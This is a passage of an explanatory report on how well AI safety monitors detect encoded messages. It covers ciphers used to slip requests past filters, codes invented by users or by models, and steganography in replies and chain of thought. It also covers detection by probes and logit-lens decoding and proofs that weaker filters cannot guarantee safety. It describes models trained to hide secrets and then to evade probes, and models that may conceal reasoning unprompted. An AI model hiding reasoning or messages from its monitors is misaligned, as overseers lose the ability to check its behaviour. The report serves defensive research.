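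The false alarms would therefore remain while the flag caught fewer harmful exchanges. If the share of harmful exchanges with encoded text fell from 30% to 3%, the likelihood ratio would fall from 60 to 6, and the flag would pick out about 16,700 harmless exchanges for every harmful one. If the share fell to 0.5%, the ratio would be 1 and the flag would be no better than choosing exchanges at random.

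Fewer catches could also mean that the rule was working. If attackers give up encodings and write in plain English, a content-based monitor is more likely to interpret their requests correctly, and the rule has prevented harm without catching anyone. How much harm it prevents depends on what attackers do instead. They might switch to another format that the monitor handles just as badly, and the most effective attack in Zhu and colleagues' tests used no cipher.

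How a monitor responds to encoded messages affects how quickly attackers learn what it blocks. Anthropic describes one AI lab that tried to extract Claude's reasoning with more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique. Most failed, and the lab then used the successful ones in a larger campaign. If a monitor refuses every encoded message, someone can discover the rule by sending a harmless proverb in base64. They would learn very little if the monitor escalated the proverb and then let it through.

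## Does the signal survive models that can invent their own codes?

An attacker who gives up base64 can switch to a code that no filter has on its list, because a capable model can learn a new code or invent one. How much a monitor can still infer from the format depends on how the code arose and what it looks like.

### Where a new code comes from

A user can teach the model a code in conversation, as the friends in the spy game did when they agreed that "teapot" meant no. A customer of a fine-tuning service can teach it a code through training examples, so that no conversation ever includes an explanation of the code.

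A user can also ask the model to invent the code. A puzzle maker might want a new cipher for a treasure hunt, with the first clue written in it. The request is in plain English, and the reply usually includes the key, because otherwise nobody could solve the clue.

Finally, a model might hide information without being asked. Researchers worry about this mainly in the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, which developers can monitor for signs of trouble. If training penalises a model for writing certain things there, the model may learn to convey them in other words. Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Now You (Still) See Me*, cite a 2025 experiment in which such pressure produced hidden conventions.

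| Origin of the code | Example | What a format-based flag can detect |
|---|---|---|
| The user teaches it | "Teapot" means no | Nothing, unless the code looks strange |
| The model devises it on request | A new cipher for a treasure hunt | The scrambled clue, but not the plain request |
| The model hides information unprompted | Codewords in its own working | Usually nothing |

A format-based flag depends on how a code looks, which novelty changes little. A letter cipher that a model has just invented looks as scrambled as a well-known one, so a monitor can notice it without being able to read it. Sweigart tested several models with a message encoded by shifting each letter thirteen places, which only asked them to reply with a name if they understood. Claude Opus 4.6's safety filters paused the chat. Since the plain text was harmless, the filters most likely reacted to the cipher.

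Private codewords and good steganography look like ordinary writing, so a format-based flag misses them whether the code is new or old. If models get better at using them, the flag will increasingly catch only people who make no effort to hide the code, such as the puzzle maker.

### How well models handle codes

Small models are bad at working in cipher, which used to limit how useful an invented cipher could be. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* compares models of different sizes on school science questions, in plain text and in a letter-substitution cipher the models had learned. The gap between the two scores shrank as the models grew. But even the 70-billion-parameter model that Youstra and colleagues chose for their benchmark couldn't write replies in two stronger ciphers, so they left both out.

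They call the pattern a scaling law, which is a strong term for a result from one cipher and one set of questions. But in Zhu and colleagues' later tests on five Claude models, losses from ciphers also shrank as the models became more capable.

Other results from 2025 also look modest now. In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) couldn't get any of four open models to reason legibly in ROT13 just by asking, even on a question about the capital of Hawaii. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) summarises two further studies, *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* and *All Code, No Thought*, as finding that models could reason in simple codes when told to, but that this ability declined as the text they had to produce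 became more complex.

Breaking a cipher without the key was even harder. *CipherBank*, by Li, Pei and colleagues, contains 2,358 decryption problems based on 262 texts. Even o1 and DeepSeek-R1, then among the strongest reasoning models, struggled with its classical ciphers.

By autumn 2026 this had changed. *‘Mixed feelings’* (The Straits Times, 2026), a story from the news agency AFP, describes how the engineer Carter Church used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to read a coded letter sent to one of Napoleon's generals in 1809. The model broke the cipher in six hours, and Church needed to know very little about codebreaking. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said that people had used AI to crack most of the list since mid-September. In November, *Un dispaccio nazista rimasto segreto per 85 anni decifrato in 10 ore* (Sciortino, 2026) reported that a Bloomberg employee with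 no experience had used the same model to break a 1941 message encrypted with Enigma, the German cipher machine.

A model that can break an unknown cipher can almost certainly follow one that a user explains, at least if it has time to think. But developers can build monitors from the same models, so the improvement helps detection as well as evasion. Detection therefore depends on how capable the monitor is relative to the model it guards.

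### Too little time or too little text

Church's six hours on the Napoleonic letter would be far too long for a monitor on live traffic. Ant Group's monitor scores a message in about 50 milliseconds, roughly 400,000 times faster. Church told AFP that AI mostly brings persistence to codebreaking, but a monitor that spends so little time on each message can't be persistent.

The guarded model usually has little time to decode a message, too. A user who wants a useful answer needs a code that the model can read while it replies, which rules out anything as difficult as Enigma. The model also has the key. A monitor of similar ability can read the code just as easily if it has the same key, but otherwise it has to break the code without it, as Church did.

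Some encoded messages are too short to decode without the key, however capable the reader is. A monitor that sees only "qjm" and knows it is a letter-substitution cipher can't tell whether the word is "tea", "cat" or any other word with three different letters. Such a cipher has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, and by the standard estimate a reader needs roughly 25 to 30 letters of English before only one key gives sensible text. Similarly, Tomokiyo expects some historical ciphers to stay unsolved for years because too little relevant data survives to help AI solve them.

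Codewords such as "teapot" are harder to decode, because even the best codebreaker would need to see the message in which the friends agreed on them.

### Hidden messages in ordinary prose

In *STEGOGUARD-LM*, Dimgba and Williams (2026) tested how well a monitor can find hidden messages from the text alone. They generated ordinary replies with two open models and used three methods to hide short messages in the replies. Their detector used 17 measurements, most based on how predictable the text was to two other language models. A separate scanner looked for invisible characters.

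The table gives results for 104 replies in which all three methods worked. At the strict setting, the developers aimed to flag about 1% of clean replies. At the sensitive setting, the system rewrote every reply it flagged, except those with invisible characters, which it cleaned instead. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.

| How the message was hidden | Size of message | Flagged, strict setting | Message destroyed, sensitive setting |
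|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | 8 bits | 104 of 104 | 104 of 104 |
| Restricted choice of each token | 1 bit per token | 51 of 104 | 104 of 104 |
| Choice of synonyms | 1 to 4 bits | 1 of 104 | 72 of 104 |

At the strict setting, the detector also flagged 1 of the 104 clean replies, the same rate as for synonym messages, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1. The sensitive setting caught more synonym messages, but the system also rewrote 35 of the 104 clean replies. Rewriting destroyed nearly every synonym message it reached, so the detector must have flagged about 73 of them, which gives a ratio of only about 2.

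The messages that were hardest to detect carried only four bits each, enough to pick one of 16 options that the two sides agreed on beforehand. A 100-word recipe takes several hundred bits even when well compressed, so sending one this way would take more than a hundred replies. Synonym codes are therefore a poor way to deliver long instructions, but good enough for leaking a password.

This trade-off doesn't necessarily hold for every method. Dimgba and Williams cite a method that hides one text inside another of the same length, and a 2026 study in which AI agents with tools built sophisticated steganographic systems. They also describe theoretical methods that leave the statistics of the text unchanged. If such a method worked perfectly, no test on the text alone could do better than chance. Dimgba and Williams tested none of these methods, and all the replies in their study came from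 models with about 7 billion parameters.

A developer can also skip detection and rewrite every reply. When Dimgba and Williams did this, 103 of the 104 synonym messages became unrecoverable, and so did every message in the restricted tokens. The developer doesn't need to know the code or even suspect that one exists. However, some hiding methods are designed to survive paraphrase, and rewriting also changes harmless replies. It would ruin the puzzle maker's acrostic, for example, and might change a programmer's code or a lawyer's wording. Dimgba and Williams measured the damage to clean replies only with other models, which can miss a changed fact.

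### What the recipient gains

Strange wording in a model's chain of thought is an unreliable sign of hidden content. Anwar and colleagues show an odd passage from OpenAI's o3 and say it is unclear whether the words are a code or harmless. Fang and Marks mention a report that GPT-5 used the word "marinade" in its reasoning for no obvious reason. Training can leave harmless quirks like these, and a well-designed code would not use odd wording.

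The usual definition of steganography doesn't help much either. It compares a suspicious text with samples of innocent text, but nobody has a collection of model reasoning that is known to be innocent. Anwar and colleagues therefore ignore how the text looks and ask who can use it. They compare the intended recipient with an equally able outsider who doesn't know the code:

gap = (recipient's score with the message − recipient's score without it) − (outsider's score with the message − outsider's score without it)

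Suppose the quiz host suspects that a message contains hidden answers. A contestant scores 25% without the message and 75% with it, a gain of 50 points. An equally good player from another team goes from 25% to 35%, a gain of 10. The 40-point difference between their gains, divided by the contestant's gain, is 0.8, so the outsider missed 80% of the message's benefit. If both had gained 50 points, the difference would be zero, and the message would just be a good hint.

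To test the measure, Anwar and colleagues trained models to track a series of coin flips while writing their reasoning in codewords. One model wrote "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. Another could use those words or "East" for heads and "West" for tails. Other models then tried to use the reasoning.

| Codewords in the reasoning | Codewords the outsider knew | Share of the value that the outsider missed |
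|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.70 |

The outsider was missing two codewords in both of the last two rows, yet the results are very different. Someone who already knows that "Sun" means heads can probably guess what "East" means in the same place. Counting unknown words would therefore be a poor substitute for measuring what the outsider can do.

When Anwar and colleagues made the outsider think for longer, the gap shrank, and the outsider more often worked out that "Sun" meant heads. In a separate test, they trained GPT-4.1 to write in a cipher and asked other models to extract a piece of information from its text. Outsiders based on GPT-4.1 did better than those based on the newer GPT-5. This may be because models from the same family tend towards the same codes, though GPT-5's stricter safeguards could also explain the difference.

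The measure can be misleading when the outsider is a weak model. With lightly ciphered reasoning, a small model gained more from the text than the recipient did because it started from a lower score, so the gap was negative. The result also depends on the task. ROT13 leaves digits unchanged, so an outsider could use ciphered working to answer maths questions but couldn't tell whether the text mentioned being in a test.

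The method requires that the developer can intercept the message and show it to both readers, judge their responses in a controlled setting, and see the effect soon enough to measure it. A model's reasoning meets these requirements because the recipient is the model itself. A user with a private code is much harder to test, since the developer can't replay the message to that user. The developer could give the same model the message with and without the earlier conversation, but innocent replies would produce a gap too, because a reply like "the second one" means little to a reader who hasn't seen the question.

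Some hidden information produces no gap. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications in a warmer or colder tone depending on the applicant's nationality, without mentioning it. Any capable reader could use the tone, so the gap wasn't positive and the summaries didn't count as steganography. The summaries were still discriminatory, and a developer would need another check to catch that.

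According to Anwar and colleagues, Anthropic was the only leading AI company that had publicly reported testing its models for encoded reasoning. Its test uses another model to paraphrase a finished model's reasoning, then trains an earlier version of the finished model on the originals and on the paraphrases. If the earlier version learns more from the originals, they may contain something that the paraphrases lost. Anwar and colleagues point out that the test could miss a code that survives paraphrase or that the earlier version fails to learn, and that it could wrongly suggest a code if a careless paraphrase drops legitimate steps. Their own method avoids the paraphrase but needs a trustworthy outsider as capable as the model being tested, which may be hard to find for the world's strongest model.

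### Decoding from inside the model

Earlier tests showed that probes can flag harmful text in ciphers they weren't trained on. Fang and Marks went further and tried to recover the whole text without giving their decoder the cipher's rule.

They trained a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 to reason in ROT13 and answer in English. They then asked it 50 questions that took more than one step to answer, such as naming the capital of the first American woman astronaut's birth state. Decoding took three steps:

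1. As the model wrote its ciphered reasoning, they recorded its activations and applied the logit lens. This technique takes the activations from a middle layer and passes them straight to the model's last step, which turns activations into words. The result is the word that the model seems to have in preparation at that layer.
2. They dropped repeated words and words with low confidence. For a question about the US president in 1905, this left fragments such as "so figure out capital city state where US president 190 was born".
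3. They gave the fragments to a small language model, told it that the transcript was corrupted, and asked for a readable version.

A larger model then scored how closely the result matched the real reasoning. Layer 58 worked best, and reconstructions from it scored much higher than those from layer 40, where the words were mostly nonsense. Dropping low-confidence words improved the reconstructions significantly.

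The model apparently formed English words internally and converted them to ROT13 late in the process. This helps anyone monitoring a model that was taught a cipher, but the training may have encouraged the model to work this way. Fang and Marks made their examples by converting the model's own English reasoning letter by letter, and they changed the model only slightly. They acknowledge that a model that develops its own code during training might not form English words first, so their result is least informative about models that hide information unprompted.

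The test was also narrow in that its fifty questions had almost the same wording, which makes it easier for a language model to fill gaps with a good guess, though Fang and Marks did compare their scores with those for reasoning from randomly paired questions. Like any language model used as a decoder, the one in the last step can also produce a fluent sentence that was not in the original.

A monitor may be able to detect particular ideas in ciphered reasoning without recovering the whole text. Fang and Marks also built probes for single ideas, such as the astronaut Sally Ride, using the model's activations on plain text. The probes' signal peaked where the ciphered reasoning mentioned the idea. A developer who knows which few subjects are dangerous could probe for those directly.

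Hidden messages are harder to detect in ordinary-looking text. Westphal and colleagues trained five open models to hide a four-character secret from the prompt in a fluent reply. They then checked whether a probe could predict the secret better from each model's activations than from those of the same model before this training. With thresholds set for a 5% false-positive rate, at least one of their two kinds of probe detected each of the five models.

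Further training against the probes let all five models evade both kinds of probe. Westphal and colleagues then restored detection in all five by testing with prompts that followed one fixed sentence template and varied only in topic. According to them, the models had spread the secret across harmless variation in wording, and the template removed most of that variation.

This is encouraging, but the probe learns from prompts whose secrets the tester already knows, so it suits an audit of a model better than a check on live messages. The restored detection also came from prompts the models hadn't trained against, so a developer would be wise to keep such prompts private.

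### What a weaker filter can't guarantee

Most monitors are smaller and faster than the model they guard. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that a filter like this can't guarantee safety for every model. The 2026 version is titled *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*.

The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which anyone can create quickly but nobody can solve without a set amount of work. The classic version starts with a number r and squares it t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n:

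solution = r^(2^t) mod n

With r = 2, n = 77 and t = 10, the successive values are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so the solution is 16. The puzzle's creator knows that 77 is 7 × 11 and can take a shortcut. Subtracting one from each factor and multiplying the results gives 60. Dividing 2¹⁰, or 1,024, by 60 leaves a remainder of 4, and 2⁴ is 16. In a real puzzle, n is so large that nobody else can find its factors in reasonable time. Everyone else has to do the squarings one after another, so extra computers don't help.

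Ball and colleagues use such puzzles to show that harmful prompts can exist which one specially constructed model understands but a much faster filter can't distinguish from ordinary ones. The user and the model don't need to share a secret. The result depends on several assumptions:

- The filter has much less computing time than the model. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) put this as a filter "substantially cheaper than the model it guards".
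- The filter works from outside, without access to the model's weights when it is in use.
- Ordinary prompts are varied, and the filter has to let nearly all of them through. Otherwise it could simply refuse everything.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. Cryptographers widely assume this but haven't proved it. A quantum computer would break the squaring version, though newer versions use problems that may resist one.

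This is a worst-case result. It shows that some model exists for which every fast filter fails, and that model is unusual in that it looks for puzzles in its prompts and solves them. It doesn't estimate how often filters fail on the models people actually use. But a company that wants a guarantee covering any model, including one whose training it doesn't fully understand, can't get it from a fast external filter.

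Filters that rewrite prompts face a similar barrier. Ball and colleagues prove that if some watermark (a hidden statistical mark in a model's text) can survive a given set of edits, a hidden request can survive them too.

Their result on replies is more surprising, because it holds even when the filter reads both the prompt and the reply and runs for longer than the model. Here the harm becomes apparent only after far more computation than either the filter or the model can do. Their example is a complex business plan that saves money by subtly steering a company away from certain clients. A filter as capable as the model might approve the plan, since the model itself may be unable to work out the consequences.

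The proofs show that an external filter with fewer resources than the model can fail. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety requires a filter with equal resources and access to the model's internals, but the proofs don't establish whether such a filter would work.

The result on prompts also applies to escalation. A classifier that uses little compute and reads only the text can't reliably choose which of these prompts to send to a stronger check, because it can't tell them apart. An activation probe also uses little compute, but the argument doesn't cover it, because it reads the activations after the guarded model has done the heavy computation.

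### When detection can keep pace

A monitor is most likely to detect invented codes when it is as capable as the model it monitors and has access to the whole exchange and the model's activations, but each of these conditions is harder to meet than it sounds.

Equal capability has to include time to think, because extra thinking helped the outsider so much in the coin-flip test. Another copy of the same model may be the most natural reader of its codes, but it is also the hardest to trust. Youstra and colleagues note that a customer who fine-tunes a model can choose training data that undermines its ability to monitor itself. If a model hides information unprompted, a copy of it might also overlook that habit. An unmodified model from the same family is a reasonable compromise, although running one on every message could roughly double the cost.

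The whole exchange matters because a model can't use a private code it has never encountered. If someone taught it the code, the key is in the conversation, the model's memory of earlier conversations or the customer's training data, and the developer can look in all three. An exchange classifier that reads only the current conversation will miss a code taught in an earlier one. If the model devised the code during its own training, the key may not be written down anywhere, and the developer has to rely on the model's activations or on what the recipient gains from the message.

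A company that runs its own model can easily access the model's activations. Outside auditors usually can't, and Ball and colleagues argue that government auditors should be able to. Monitoring activations offers no protection once people can download a model, because they can run the model without the monitor.

The final system that Cunningham and colleagues tested, with a probe on all traffic and a classifier for suspicious exchanges, largely meets these conditions. But its classifier was built from Claude Haiku 4.5, which can't read every cipher that larger Claude models can. When the classifier can't read a cipher, the system depends on the probe, or on the classifier detecting that someone has proposed a code.
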